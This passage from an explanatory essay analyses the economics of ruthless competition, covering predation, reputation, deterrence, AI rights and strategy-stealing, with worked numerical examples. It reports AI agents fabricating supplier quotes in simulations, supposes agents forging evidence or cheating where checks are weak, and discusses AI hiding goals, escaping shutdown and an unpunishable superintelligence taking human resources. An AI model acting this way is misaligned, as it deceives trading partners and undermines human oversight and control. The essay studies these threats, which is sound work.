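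### Driving a rival out

So far the weaker firm has usually survived. Suppose each firm also has fixed costs, such as rent, of 600 per period. Against an ordinary rival, a firm earns 900 before fixed costs and 300 after them. Against an aggressor, it earns only 506.25 before fixed costs and loses about 94 per period, so it will eventually leave. The aggressor can then keep making 45 units, because a monopolist would make the same amount. The price rises from 32.5 to 55, the aggressor earns 2,025 before its own fixed costs, and the concentration index reaches 10,000. The same thing happens whenever the rival's fixed costs are between 506.25 and 900.

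If the rival's fixed costs are lower, the aggressor has to price more aggressively. Suppose it engages in a form of predation, charging its unit cost of 10 for four periods. It gives up 900 per period, while the rival earns nothing towards its fixed costs and runs out of money. The aggressor then earns 1,125 more per period than before the price war, until another firm enters.

If each period is worth 0.9 of the one before, the price war costs

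900 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) ≈ 3,095

and a monopoly that lasts n periods is worth an extra

1,125 × 0.9⁴ × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 ≈ 7,381 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

Five periods of monopoly bring in about 3,023, which is slightly too little, and six bring in 3,458. Predation therefore pays only if nobody enters for at least six periods. The answer changes quickly with the amount of money the rival has in reserve:

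| Periods the rival can hold out | Monopoly needed to recover the loss |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 periods |
| 4 | 6 periods |
| 6 | 12 periods |
| 8 | Never recovered |

In the last case, even a permanent monopoly would come too late to be worth the wait. The predator also has to pay its own fixed costs throughout, so it needs more money than its victim. A rival with a rich parent company or a bank willing to keep lending can make predation pointless just by showing that it has this backing.

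The economist John McGee made a broader objection in *Predatory Price Cutting* (1958), after reading the trial record of the case that broke up Standard Oil. He found little evidence in it for the common belief that the company had ruined its competitors with low prices, and argued that it had mostly bought them, which was cheaper. A predator usually sells more than its victim, so it loses more in a price war. If the victim goes bankrupt, a new owner can also buy its equipment at a low price and start competing again.

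The example supports his argument, because four periods of price war waste monopoly profits worth about 6,964, which the two firms could share by merging at the start. But competition authorities would now probably block a merger between the only two firms in a market. The price at which the rival would sell also depends on whether it believes the threat. If it expects to keep earning 900 a period, its business is worth 9,000 before fixed costs, and it won't sell for less. If it expects a price war that it will lose, it may accept almost anything. So a predator may never have to cut its prices if rivals believe its threats.

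### Making the threat believable

In *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978), Reinhard Selten gave a reason why rivals should not believe such a threat. He imagined a chain with shops in twenty towns. In each town in turn, a local competitor decides whether to open. If it does, the chain decides whether to fight it or share the market. Using the example market's figures, the chain earns 2,025 in a town if nobody enters, 900 if it shares, and nothing if it fights by selling at cost. If a competitor pays 300 to set up, it gains 600 when the chain shares and loses 300 when the chain fights.

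In the last town, the chain has no later competitors to deter. Sharing earns it 900 and fighting earns nothing, so it shares, and the competitor enters. Everyone can predict this in the nineteenth town, so a fight there would not change what happens in the twentieth, and the chain shares again. The same reasoning applies in every earlier town, so the chain earns 20 × 900 = 18,000 in total. If it had fought in two towns and scared off the other eighteen competitors, it would have earned 36,450. Selten accepted the logic but said he would fight early on if he ran the chain.

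*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) and *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) explained how that could be rational. Suppose competitors think there is a small chance that the chain is "tough", meaning it prefers to fight. An ordinary chain then has a reason to fight early, because sharing even once would prove that it isn't tough. Competitors know the chain might be an ordinary one pretending to be tough, but they stay out because they would lose money either way.

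Even a small chance that the chain is tough can keep competitors out when many towns remain. With these payoffs, a competitor stays out of the last town only if it thinks the chain is more than two thirds likely to fight. In Kreps and Wilson's model, the chance of toughness needed to keep a competitor out is (2/3)ⁿ when n towns remain, which is 67% in the last town, 1.7% with ten towns to go and 0.03% at the start. The reputation therefore protects the chain's monopoly in most towns and weakens only near the end.

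AI could make tough firms a practical possibility, because an owner can write an agent that prefers to fight. If many shops ran on the same model, a fight in one might also frighten competitors of all the others. But sharing a model could also weaken the threat, because a competitor that could rent a copy of the agent might test whether it fights in a simulated last town. If it didn't, and the agent behaved the same way in a real town, the competitor would no longer have to wonder whether the chain was tough, and the chain's reputation depends on that doubt.

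### The recoupment test

US courts take into account how hard it is to profit from predatory pricing. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco* (1993), a maker of cheap generic cigarettes accused Brown & Williamson, a larger competitor, of selling generics at a loss to force generic prices up. The Supreme Court held that a firm claiming predatory pricing must prove that the accused firm priced below an appropriate measure of its costs and had a realistic chance of recouping the loss later through higher prices. The Court thought a jury could have found that Brown & Williamson sold below cost and meant to harm its competitor. But the claim failed because the company had only about 12% of the cigarette market and would have needed other manufacturers to raise prices along with it.

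The predator in the example market would escape this test even earlier, because the test requires a price below cost and its price of 10 equals its unit cost. Suppose instead that it charged 5 and supplied all 95 units that customers would then want. It would lose 475 a period on top of the 900 it gave up, and it would need at least ten periods of monopoly to make up for a four-period price war. The victim would have to show that nobody was likely to enter the market in that time.

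The aggressor can also drive out a rival with the same costs without breaking the legal rule against pricing below cost. Its price of 32.5 is far above its unit cost, and still above its full cost per unit of about 23 if it has fixed costs of 600. Courts accept this gap in the rule because low prices normally help customers, and a stricter rule might make honest firms afraid to cut their prices.

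AI agents leave better evidence of their plans than most managers do. A court would certainly consider a written chain of reasoning that proposed to bankrupt a competitor and then raise prices. But hostile intent is not enough under *Brooke Group*, and the competitor would still have to prove that the predator priced below cost and had a prospect of recouping its losses.

### Rivals who refuse to yield

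An aggressor gains because its rival cuts production, and the rival can refuse at modest cost. An ordinary firm that keeps making 30 units earns 450 instead of 506.25, a loss of about 56. The aggressor then earns 337.5 less than it expected, leaving it with the same 675 as the spiteful firm. A rival known for refusing to cut back can therefore make aggression unprofitable from the start.

*Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages* shows that moving first helps only against a rival that has not already committed to responding aggressively. In the example market, a firm that chooses its output first and shows it to its rival makes 45 units and earns 1,012.5, while the rival earns 506.25. If both owners can set their managers' incentives before anyone produces, the second firm's owner gives its manager a strong reward for sales, and the first firm, knowing this, produces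 less. The first firm then earns 450 and the second 675.

There is little evidence on whether AI agents would yield to an aggressor. In Deshpande and Jacobson's experiments, GPT-4 adapted to an opponent with a fixed output, but that opponent produced only the competitive amount. Fish and colleagues found that concern about price wars helped keep language models' prices high. An agent with that concern might readily give way to an aggressor. Bichler and colleagues report that when a simple program always undercut language models, the models set a high price and let the program raise its own price to follow. This avoided a price war but left the program with the lower price. Agents with different instructions might fight back.

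So aggression wins only if rivals can see the commitment and choose to yield to it. Driving them out also requires more money than they have and a market that new firms are slow to enter. AI agents could make commitments easier to write, but they could also speed up entry if newcomers can rent equally good agents. None of these conditions requires deceit. A firm that never lies can still announce that it will make 45 units, and its rivals have more reason to believe it than to believe a firm that has broken eleven agreements.

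## When restraint pays

A reputation for keeping promises can be worth money, even to an agent that cares only about money. Suppose an AI agent buys from the same supplier every period and earns 10 from each trade. It then gets a chance to gain 50 by falsely claiming that a delivery arrived damaged. If the supplier finds out, it stops dealing with the agent, and a court fines the agent 100.

If each period counts for 0.9 of the one before, losing the supplier costs

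10 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 10 × 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 90

With the fine, getting caught costs 190. If detection is certain, cheating costs 190 and gains only 50, so even an agent without scruples behaves honestly. If the chance of detection is 10%, the expected cost is only 19, so cheating is profitable. Cheating breaks even when the chance of detection is 50 ÷ 190, or about 26%.

Repeated cheating can earn an agent more than honesty, even though the agent will probably get caught eventually. If each attempt has a 10% chance of being caught, the agent has a 65% chance of getting caught within ten periods. It can still expect to earn about 263 in total by cheating every time, compared with 100 by dealing honestly.

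### What changes the threshold

The 26% threshold depends on what the agent stands to lose:

| Situation | Cost of getting caught | Cheating pays if the chance of detection is below |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier stops trading | 190 | 26% |
| Nine similar partners hear about it and also stop | 1,000 | 5% |
| The agent is impatient (each period counts for half the last) | 110 | 45% |
| The trade was about to end anyway | 100 | 50% |
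| The agent has nothing a court can take | 90 | 56% |

Word of mouth makes the largest difference to whether restraint pays. AI could spread it faster, since suppliers' agents could share records of false claims within seconds. If many firms use the same model, one exposed fraud might also make partners wary of all those firms. But if an agent can easily start again under a new name, being exposed only forces it to win new partners.

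Reputation also matters less towards the end of a relationship. The agents in Vending-Bench were told that their businesses would run for one year, so by the last weeks they had little future trade to protect.

As part of a wider case for AI rights, the 2025 forum post *Beyond Control* argues that civil penalties become a real deterrent once an AI has assets to lose. Today the AI's principal would pay the fine. That should deter the principal and an obedient agent, but not an agent that doesn't care what happens to its principal.

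Advanced AI could raise or lower the chance of detection. A supplier's agent could compare every damage claim with photographs and delivery records, which would take a human clerk too long, but the buyer's agent could forge the photographs. It could also cheat only when detection is unlikely, so a high average chance of detection is not enough to deter it. If the supplier inspects large orders and ignores small ones, a ruthless buyer will cheat on the small ones.

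Random inspections would help. If the supplier checks 30% of orders at random and a check always exposes a false claim, cheating never pays. If each check costs 5, this adds an average of 1.50 to the cost of an order. The method fails if the buyer's agent can predict or fool the checks, which seems less likely when the two firms' agents are equally capable than when one is far ahead.

### Predation without punishment

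*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) examines what would restrain an AI that no court or government could punish. Thompson's artificial superintelligence (ASI) gives no weight to human welfare and needs zinc to make paperclips, but people own the zinc. He is writing about humanity's survival, but much of his reasoning would also apply to a dominant company and its suppliers.

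Thompson first assumes a government strong enough to punish theft. The ASI still steals if punishing it would harm people more than the theft did, because it can predict that they won't punish it. He then assumes that punishment is impossible and gives three reasons why the ASI might still take less than everything.

**People can leave for a rival.** Suppose several equally strong ASIs each control one area. If the local ASI takes everything, it gains 100 at once, but people move much of their production to a rival's area and it gets only 10 in each later period. If it takes 40 each period, people stay. With δ as the value today of one unit next period, taking the smaller amount is better if

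δ × (100 − 10) ≥ 100 − 40

so δ must be at least 0.67. The amounts are only illustrative, but the condition is Thompson's. He calls the result a "market for theft", in which the ASIs compete for people by robbing them less.

**A monopolist has a stake in what people produce.** People who can't leave can still stop producing goods they expect to lose. The same formula applies, but here the later takings fall because people work less or have lost their equipment. Thompson borrows this argument from the economist Mancur Olson, who used it to explain why a secure autocrat taxes people instead of robbing them of everything. The ASI might bind itself to a fixed tax, because people who trust the limit will produce more.

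**People can withhold future output.** Now suppose the ASI has only one opportunity to take anything. Each person can see that it would seize any surplus, so they produce just enough to live on, without having to organize a strike. The ASI can steal the little they have, ignore them, or pay in advance for zinc they haven't mined yet. If the zinc is worth 50 to it on delivery and ignoring people is worth 40, it pays in advance as long as the wait reduces the zinc's value by no more than a fifth. Thompson adapts this part from research on how producers in precolonial west central Africa dealt with bandits.

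By his account, the worst outcome happens only if people cannot punish the ASI, they cannot leave, and the ASI is impatient. He expects a digital mind to be patient because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. He warns against a safety proposal to build AIs that care only about the near future, since a powerful AI of that kind would have less reason to leave people anything.

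This restraint is not good treatment. Thompson compares the monopolist ASI to a rational slave-owner, who provides food and health care because they increase output.

### Assumptions behind the three reasons

An ASI that expects to live a long time can still be impatient if it can invest what it takes. If its investments grow by 50% each period, a unit of resources next period is worth only 0.67 units today, which is the threshold in the example. If it can double its resources each period, δ falls to 0.5 and taking everything is better. A fast-growing AI economy could make an immortal ASI act impatiently, as could the fear that a rival will soon replace it.

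The argument about rivals assumes that people can move their production. An ASI strong enough to take everything would gain from preventing that first, but Thompson's model leaves out that option. When the ASI pays in advance, it can seize the little that people have if they fail to deliver, but the game ends once they deliver. If the ASI could then take the payment back, people would have little reason to mine the zinc. It would also have little reason to pay them if it could force them to work.

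All three reasons also depend on the ASI needing what people produce. If its machines can run the mines, taking everything gets it 100 now and 45 in every later period, while leaving people in charge gets it 40 per period. Taking everything is then better however patient the ASI is. A more patient ASI has even more reason to do it, because it puts more value on the extra 5 it will earn in each later period.

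Thompson's answer is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. An ASI might mine zinc faster than people but have more valuable uses for its computing power, such as engineering. It would then do better to leave the mining to people.

That is a good reason to expect some trade, but it doesn't guarantee that people could live on what they earned. If a machine can do an hour's mining for one cent, the ASI has no reason to pay a person more than that. The land that grows the person's food might also be worth more to the ASI as a site for solar panels. If the ASI can cheaply build more machines and computers, mining takes little away from its engineering.

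Thompson briefly considers an ASI that doesn't rely on people for anything. He thinks it would have little reason to steal, although it might do great harm through pollution, which people could pay it to stop. This is reassuring only if the ASI also has no use for people's property. An ASI that doesn't need miners may still want the zinc, and if it can take the zinc for free, people can't use it as payment.

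An older economic argument for restraint does not depend on human labour. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Gans points out that an AI built to make paperclips would have no special ability to seize resources when first switched on. It would have to gain that ability, for example by creating other AIs to seize resources for it. But it might be unable to control those AIs, and so might decide not to create them. Thompson avoids this problem by assuming that his ASI can control its subordinates. A firm's owner would face a similar danger, because agents that are ruthless towards everyone are also a threat to the firm.

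### Giving an AI something to lose

The threat of losing future trade won't deter an agent from cheating if it gets nothing from honest trade. Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, proposes to change this by giving AI agents legal rights, such as the right to own property, make contracts and sue. He expects some advanced agents to have goals that people don't share. Such agents have a strong reason to hide those goals and try to escape if their owners can shut them down or modify them at any time. Being able to earn and keep money would let them pursue their goals openly.

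Barnett also uses the example of a paperclip-maker, but one with roughly human abilities. Theft or fraud could get it imprisoned or switched off, and then it would make no paperclips. Buying materials and selling services would be a safer way to make more paperclips. In the supplier example, legal rights make possible both the trade worth 90 and the property that a court can take in fines. Barnett excludes agents that want to steal for its own sake, which he thinks would be rare. He would also keep some controls on AIs alongside the rights.

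Steven Byrnes, who predicts ruthless superintelligence, replied in the comments that this was like giving burglars money so that they wouldn't need to pick locks. He argued that however much the law allows, a capable agent that wants something the law forbids will look for sneaky ways to get it. An AI that can own property can make more paperclips than one that can't, but it might make still more if it could also break the law in secret.

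Barnett answered that people want different things too, yet mostly live together peacefully. He cited the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that rational opponents go to war because bargaining fails, not simply because their aims differ. Both sides would usually do better with a deal that gave each what it could expect to win by fighting, because they would avoid the losses of war.

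Byrnes doubted that this helps with secret crimes. He imagined an AI that could expect to double its wealth by releasing a pandemic, even with a 40% chance of getting caught. The only possible bargain would be for people to pay the AI not to release it. That would be extortion, and the AI could ask for more five minutes later.

He also thinks human markets are a poor guide. In his view, people rarely search hard for deceptive plans and then weigh them on their merits, because nearly everyone badly wants to fit in with a culture that frowns on such plans. He thinks the economy depends on this much more than Barnett realises, and he sees no reason to expect powerful AIs to be the same.

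In the supplier example, if only one buyer in fifty ever looks for a chance to make a false claim, the supplier can leave most deliveries unchecked and lose little. But if every buyer looks, the supplier has to check more than a quarter of deliveries. Markets could survive that, but the extra checks would make trade more expensive, and some trades that now rely on trust might stop.

Barnett thinks people avoid deceptive plans mainly because such plans usually fail. His example is student cheating with ChatGPT, which became common because it works, and he expects schools to respond with measures such as supervised exams. He thinks most social behaviour comes from culture, which has kept the habits that worked, so he expects AIs in similar situations to learn similar habits.

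They could both be partly right. Incentives may have produced a habit of honesty that now stops people from noticing each new chance to cheat. Köbis and colleagues' finding about broad goals fits this, since people seem to hold back partly out of discomfort at asking for a specific lie. A language model that imitates people may pick up some of the same reluctance, but an agent that learns mainly from results would learn to be honest only where honesty is profitable.

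### How ruthless people do

Studies of people give some idea of whether being selfish and manipulative helps in a career. *People with disagreeable personalities* (Anderson, Sharps and colleagues, 2020) followed former students of American universities for about 14 years. The students had taken personality tests that measured, among other things, disagreeableness, which is how selfish, combative and manipulative a person is. In 2018 the researchers asked 457 of them about their influence at work, their control over subordinates and their rank. In a second study of 214 people, they also asked two to four of each person's co-workers.

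The numbers below show how much power changed, in standard deviations, when a trait rose by one standard deviation.

| Trait | First study (457 people) | Second study (214 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreeableness | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Extraversion | 0.25 | 0.24 |

Neither figure for disagreeableness is distinguishable from zero, and the data make an effect above about 0.15 unlikely. The result was the same in organisations with an aggressive culture, where one might expect disagreeable people to do better. Disagreeable people also did no worse than others, so the study does not show that kindness is an advantage.

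The second study suggests why. Disagreeable people intimidated others more, which was associated with having more power, but they were also less generous and helpful, which was associated with having less. The estimated effects on power were about +0.11 through intimidation and −0.16 through lack of generosity, so they roughly cancelled out.

The evidence from investment results is slightly different. In *Hedge Fund Managers With Psychopathic Tendencies Make for Worse Investors*, Ten Brinke, Kish and Keltner (2017) studied 101 managers. They watched interview videos and rated each manager's expressions, posture and manner for signs of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a calculating readiness to manipulate people). They then compared these ratings with the returns of each manager's main fund from 2005 to 2015.

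The average fund returned 7.27% a year. HedgeNordic, a news site about hedge funds, reports that managers in the top 16% for psychopathy returned 0.88 percentage points less. Over ten years, $1 million would grow to about $2.02 million at the average rate and $1.86 million at the lower rate, so the investor's profit would be about 16% smaller.

These returns went to the clients, and a manager who was bad for clients could still have earned large fees, so the study does not show that ruthless managers were poorer. Young (2017), in *Study of hedge fund managers finds psychopaths make poor investors*, adds that the decade included the global financial crisis and that judging personality from body language is a rather coarse method. Most of the managers also scored low on all three traits, according to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, which publishes the journal, so probably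 few of them were extremely ruthless.

Other research suggests that callous people don't always fail. *Examining the mechanisms linking Dark Triad traits to OCB*, a paper on personality and conduct at work, cites studies in which people with psychopathic traits sometimes rose quickly, although their employees often did worse. Ruthlessness may help people get promoted more than it helps them run a successful firm.

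Probably none of these results carry over to AI. In people, ruthlessness tends to come with other traits that are bad for business. Psychopathy includes impulsiveness, and disagreeable people are often rude even when they gain nothing by it. A ruthless AI agent could be patient and polite, and generous to anyone whose help it needed. It could in principle intimidate a weak supplier and charm a strong one, avoiding the trade-off that Anderson and colleagues found. The closest human trait is Machiavellianism, which Young reports was unrelated to the managers' returns.

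An AI agent may also depend less on colleagues. A manager who bullies a team loses its ideas and goodwill, but an agent that can do the team's work with copies of itself doesn't need them. It would still need customers and suppliers, who might be less forgiving than colleagues because they could treat one copy's fraud as evidence about all the others.

### Partners with nowhere else to go

Selfish reasons keep an agent honest mainly because a cheated partner can go elsewhere. Suppose the supplier earns 20 a period from selling to the agent, and repeated cheating would reduce that to an average of 15. The supplier would leave if it could earn 18 from another buyer, but would stay if its best alternative would bring in only 8.

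The agent then risks only the fine of 100, and no longer the loss of trade worth 90. This raises the chance of detection below which cheating is profitable from 26% to 50%. Warning other suppliers achieves little, because they have nowhere else to sell either. If the agent is also powerful enough to avoid the fine, perhaps because no supplier dares to complain, it can cheat openly.

A selfish agent could therefore deal honestly for years while it has competitors, then start cheating once it has driven them out or bought them. An agent that refuses to lie on principle would stay honest, but the two could have identical records while they still have competitors. So a clean record in a competitive market is weak evidence of how an agent would treat people who depended on it. A selfish agent also has a reason to make others depend on it, as Claude Fable 5 planned to do with a competitor in the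 vending machine simulations.

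## Whether restrained competitors can keep up

When a ruthless method is profitable, a restrained competitor can often copy most of it and leave out the part it objects to. In the vending machine simulations, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both played suppliers off against each other. Opus 4.7 made up the price quotes it bargained with, and GPT-5.5's only extra step was to get real ones.

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) applies this idea to the whole world's resources. Suppose people control 99% of them and an unaligned AI, one with goals that people would reject, controls 1%. The people can be treated as 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group can gain resources as effectively as the AI, then by symmetry each of the hundred parties should expect to end up with 1%, so people should expect to keep 99%.

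The strategy-stealing assumption, named after an argument in game theory, is that whatever the AI does to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of similar size has a matching strategy that gains it about as much. Copying is easiest when the aim is to make money, because an AI working for people can run the same business and pay the earnings to them. It is harder when a strategy depends on allies. A firm that deals mainly with those who share its values gains more if those values are common, so a majority can match a minority that does this, but not the other way round.

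Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. He thinks the most important is that people may not learn to align AI at all, in which case they would have no agent to do the copying. Five others matter for markets:

- It may be easier to build effective organisations around goals that are easy to measure. A company that aims to raise quarterly sales would then have an advantage over one that aims to make its customers better off.
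- A minority can make threats that the majority can't copy. If the owners of 1% threaten to destroy everything unless they get half, the other 99% cannot usefully threaten the same thing back.
- A reckless actor can use a profitable technology that might cause a disaster, while a careful one holds back.
- Actors with simple, explicit goals may find it easier to form a coalition, while people are still arguing about how to share the proceeds of theirs.
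- People want things other than future influence. They spend money on themselves, and some have scruples about how they get it.

If the AI starts with 1% of wealth and invests all of it, while people invest only a tenth of the other 99%, the AI makes 1 ÷ (1 + 9.9) of all investment, or about 9%. Christiano treats this as a one-time advantage, which a majority could take back by taxing savers. He accepts that an agent without scruples could also pull ahead, and that strong scruples probably break the assumption behind his argument "unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous". He expects the effect of scruples to be small but says he isn't confident.

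He concludes that the assumption is not really true but is close enough to use as an approximation. He also thinks a large majority could stop the minority instead of having to copy it. Fraud law works this way in markets. Ninety-nine honest shops don't need to match the lies of the hundredth if they can get it fined, though they have to notice the lies and outnumber the liars. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed in the comments that people who held 99% would probably keep it. He was less sure how they would come to hold 99%, since he mostly worries about developers who deploy AI they haven't aligned.

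### What an owner has to hand over

In the comments, Wei Dai raised several more problems, including that an unaligned AI might follow a plan that people can't observe or understand, and so can't copy. Christiano replied that people wouldn't need to observe the plan, because their own AI would look for good plans in the same way as the unaligned AI and find equally good ones.

Wei Dai answered that the unaligned AI plans for a long-term goal of its own, whereas Christiano wants an AI that serves its user's short-term wishes. Such an AI may fail to acquire something valuable, such as a reputation or a technology that takes years to develop, because its user doesn't see the value. Christiano said he meant wishes more like "make me money, and make sure I stay in control of the company" than "start a car company". A user who realised that competitors were collecting more useful resources would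 want the AI to collect them too.

Wei Dai was not satisfied, and compared the situation to playing chess against a superhuman AI. A player may know that the opponent is taking better positions, but can respond only by handing over every move to an AI of their own. Dai sees a basic tension between keeping an AI under its user's control and letting it compete.

The tension affects firms even if nobody lies. An owner who wants to understand each decision before approving it will be slower than one who lets an agent run the company, and an honest agent acting on its own could keep up where a closely supervised one could not. So close supervision causes some of the disadvantage that honesty seems to cause. Supervision does have some value in business. Opus 4.8, for example, paid $9,000 for a worthless membership, which its owner could have stopped by reviewing the purchase first.

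Wei Dai also thinks coordination could stay hard, whereas Christiano expects groups with different aims to reach efficient agreements eventually, because otherwise there would be some change that all of them preferred. Wei Dai added that an unaligned AI might deliberately choose methods that cause suffering, so that decent competitors would refuse to copy them. Christiano replied that it wasn't clear this was possible.

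### Handicaps that agreement cannot remove

In a 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates two problems that he thinks people often confuse. One is that competition can leave everyone worse off than they could be, as when two countries build up huge arsenals because each fears the other. Everyone in this situation wants to stop, and an agreement they can trust would solve the problem. The owners who pay their managers for sales are in this position, since both would earn more if neither did, although their customers would then pay more.

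In the other kind of competition, some values are themselves a handicap. Carlsmith's extreme example is an agent like a locust, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn up a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. An AI that wanted paperclips would consider this wasteful and would agree with its competitors not to do it. The locust would have no reason to agree, because it wants to burn resources.

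The aggressor in the example market is a milder case. If two aggressors both cut their output to 30 units, each would earn 900 instead of nothing. But they pursue only the difference between their profits, which would be zero either way, so neither would gain from the agreement. Owners who cared about profit would want it, but they would have to overrule their own agents, and rivals would then no longer believe that the agents were committed.

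One of several handicaps Carlsmith mentions that could affect firms is that an agent that refuses to lie or steal gives up whatever those methods would earn. He notes that heroes who won't cheat tend to win anyway in fiction, which is no guide to practice. In the supplier example, an agent that refuses to make a false damage claim gives up 50 each time it could have got away with one.

The most competitive strategy might also involve exploitation or suffering, and a decent firm that won this way would still count that harm as a loss. Carlsmith warns against taking too much comfort from the success of free societies. They have done well for about a century, and in that time people have tried only a small share of the possible political and economic arrangements.

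Protecting vulnerable people is costly too. Carlsmith expects human labour to become wildly uncompetitive in the long run, so a firm that keeps supporting people may get little work in return. In the example market, a firm with fixed costs of 400 survives against an aggressor with a profit of about 106. If it also spends 200 supporting former employees, it loses about 94 and eventually closes. It could easily have afforded the same spending against an ordinary firm.

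Time spent reflecting can be a handicap even when it leads to better decisions. If a firm spends a month deciding whether aggression is right, and its rival commits to 45 units in that time, the careful firm earns 506.25 instead of the 1,012.5 it could have earned by committing first. Carlsmith suggests that careless agents might gain an advantage this way even while making mistakes by their own standards.

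If agreement cannot remove a handicap, the usual answer is to stop more competitive agents from arising or growing, either by banning their creation or by limiting growth and technical progress generally. Carlsmith finds this frightening and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that they could not overthrow him. The controls might turn totalitarian or just lead to stagnation, as happens when guilds and monopolies keep newcomers out. Any authority able to keep every ruthless firm small would also hold a great deal of economic power. Carlsmith still thinks the best futures would need considerable limits on competition, at least against agents like the locust.

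One questioner in Carlsmith's audience objected that markets reward goodness, because people buy what they like and AI developers will compete to please them. Carlsmith answered that markets respond to demand weighted by money, so if the agents with money want something cruel or worthless, a market will supply it efficiently.

Another objection is that bad agents may have handicaps too. A ruthless AI agent, for example, can also be impulsive or gullible. Carlsmith admitted that he is free to pick the most dangerous opponent he can imagine, and that real competition might never produce it. But he thought refusing to lie could still be a disadvantage, even against less extreme opponents.

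A commenter on the written version gave about an 80% chance that defence will be easier than attack in space, and so estimated that even unrestricted competition with locusts would reduce the value of the future by only about 20%. Similarly, a restrained firm in a market doesn't have to grow as fast as its rivals if it can keep its customers. When a questioner said that liberal democracies already put targeted limits on competition, Carlsmith replied that his view wasn't far from that. Laws against fraud and predation are much milder than the controls he fears, but they may not work against an agent that lies only where nobody can check.

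### Which type of firm spreads

Even if firms never change how they behave, a market can change as some grow and others close. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that firms survive if they make a profit, for whatever reason, and disappear if they make losses. They only need to do better than their actual competitors, not make the largest possible profit. He compared this to a race in which all the runners loaf and the fastest still gets the prize.

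A ruthless firm that has lasted for decades may have survived by luck, so its survival doesn't show that ruthlessness kept it going. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by roads they had picked at random, when only one road had petrol stations. After a while, only the travellers on that road would still be moving, and they would look wise although they had only been lucky. He also borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off to toss coins and each pair stops when its players draw level. About a hundred pairs would still be playing ten years later.

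If survival only requires a profit, ruthless firms have little advantage in the example market. When each firm has fixed costs of 400, an ordinary firm makes a profit against any rival, and a firm closes only if it is an aggressor facing another aggressor. When fixed costs are 600, any firm facing an aggressor closes, whatever its own type, so neither type is more likely to survive.

Aggression does better when survival depends on beating a particular rival. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that when firms have market power, those that maximise profit can be less likely to survive than those that don't. The paper was a response to the economist Milton Friedman, who had suggested that the firms that survive are in effect those that maximise profit. A spiteful firm reduces its own profit and chance of survival, but may reduce its rivals' chances even more.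 In the example market, the spiteful firm earns 675 and its rival earns 450, so if only the richer firm survives, the spiteful one does.

The result is different if there are many firms in separate markets. Suppose a large population of firms forms random pairs each period, each pair competes in its own copy of the example market, and each type grows in line with its average profit. Let x be the share of aggressors. With the payoffs from the game of Chicken between ordinary firms and aggressors, the two types earn the same on average when

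900 × (1 − x) + 506.25x = 1,012.5 × (1 − x)

which gives x = 112.5 ÷ 618.75 = 2/11, or about 18%, the same threshold as in a single game.

| Share of aggressors | Average profit of ordinary firms | Average profit of aggressors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 896 | 1,002 |
| 10% | 861 | 911 |
| 18% (2/11) | 828 | 828 |
| 30% | 782 | 709 |
| 50% | 703 | 506 |

Aggressors earn more than ordinary firms on average, and so spread, until they make up 2/11 of all firms. Above that share, they meet each other too often and decline. At 2/11, an aggressor still earns twice as much as any ordinary firm it meets, but the two types earn the same on average, because two ordinary firms earn 900 each when they meet and two aggressors earn nothing. The average concentration index across all pairs would then be about 5,165, not much higher than the 5,000 of a market without aggressors.

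*Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* describes a related effect in whole economies, where profitable firms would keep growing if conditions stayed the same, but prices change as they grow. In the example, the mix of competitors changes too, and a strategy that works well while it is rare can stop working once it is common.

The figure of 2/11 also depends on ordinary firms backing down. If they all refused, aggressors would earn less than ordinary firms and die out. But each refusal costs a firm about 56, and every other firm shares the benefit. As long as any aggressors remained, firms that yielded would therefore do slightly better than those that refused, so the refusal might not last.

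### How many competitors an aggressor can hurt

Whether Schaffer's result or the 2/11 result matters more depends on how many competitors the aggressor can't hurt. If there are only two firms, a spiteful firm that gives up 225 to cost its rival 450 finishes 225 ahead. With four firms in two separate markets, it earns 675 while the others earn 450, 900 and 900, which puts it 75 behind their average of 750. With a hundred firms in fifty markets, it is about 220 behind the others' average, because it has hurt only one of its 99 competitors.

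Ten firms in a single market are more like the pair. When each makes about 8.2 units, each earns about 67. If one spiteful firm raises its output to 12 and the others don't respond, the price falls for all of them. The spiteful firm then earns about 52 and the others about 36 each, so it again earns less than before but more than its rivals.

Thousands of AI-run shops in different towns, all seeking money from the same investors, are closer to the large population. A shop that ruins its neighbour at its own expense will look worse to investors than the many shops that didn't. A few developers selling AI models worldwide are closer to Schaffer's case, since each can hurt all its competitors at once. Spite is therefore more of a danger among the companies that supply agents than among the firms that use them, and in markets that are already concentrated.

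### Machines that copy themselves

In these examples, a successful type spreads because its firms make money. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, ask what happens when AI systems also build more AI systems. The machines in their model work for ordinary profit-seeking firms, whereas Hendrycks has machines competing with people.

Each firm has one machine and decides how much electricity to give it. The machine's software determines how much of its output goes into new machines, and the rest becomes goods for people. A machine copies its software onto every machine it builds, and people cannot alter the software. The supply of electricity is fixed. Since production uses up one machine per firm, a stable economy needs each machine to build exactly one replacement. Suppose a copying error produces a machine that builds slightly more than one.

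If buyers can read the software perfectly, nobody pays for the faulty machine's copies, so its owner has no reason to give it much electricity, and it cannot multiply. If buyers can't tell machines apart, the faulty one gets the same electricity as the others, and its descendants take over. Ely and Szentes are most interested in the case in between, where buyers see roughly how many machines each machine has built. They prove that even when this information is very accurate, the only stable outcome is that every machine builds nothing but other machines and people get no goods.

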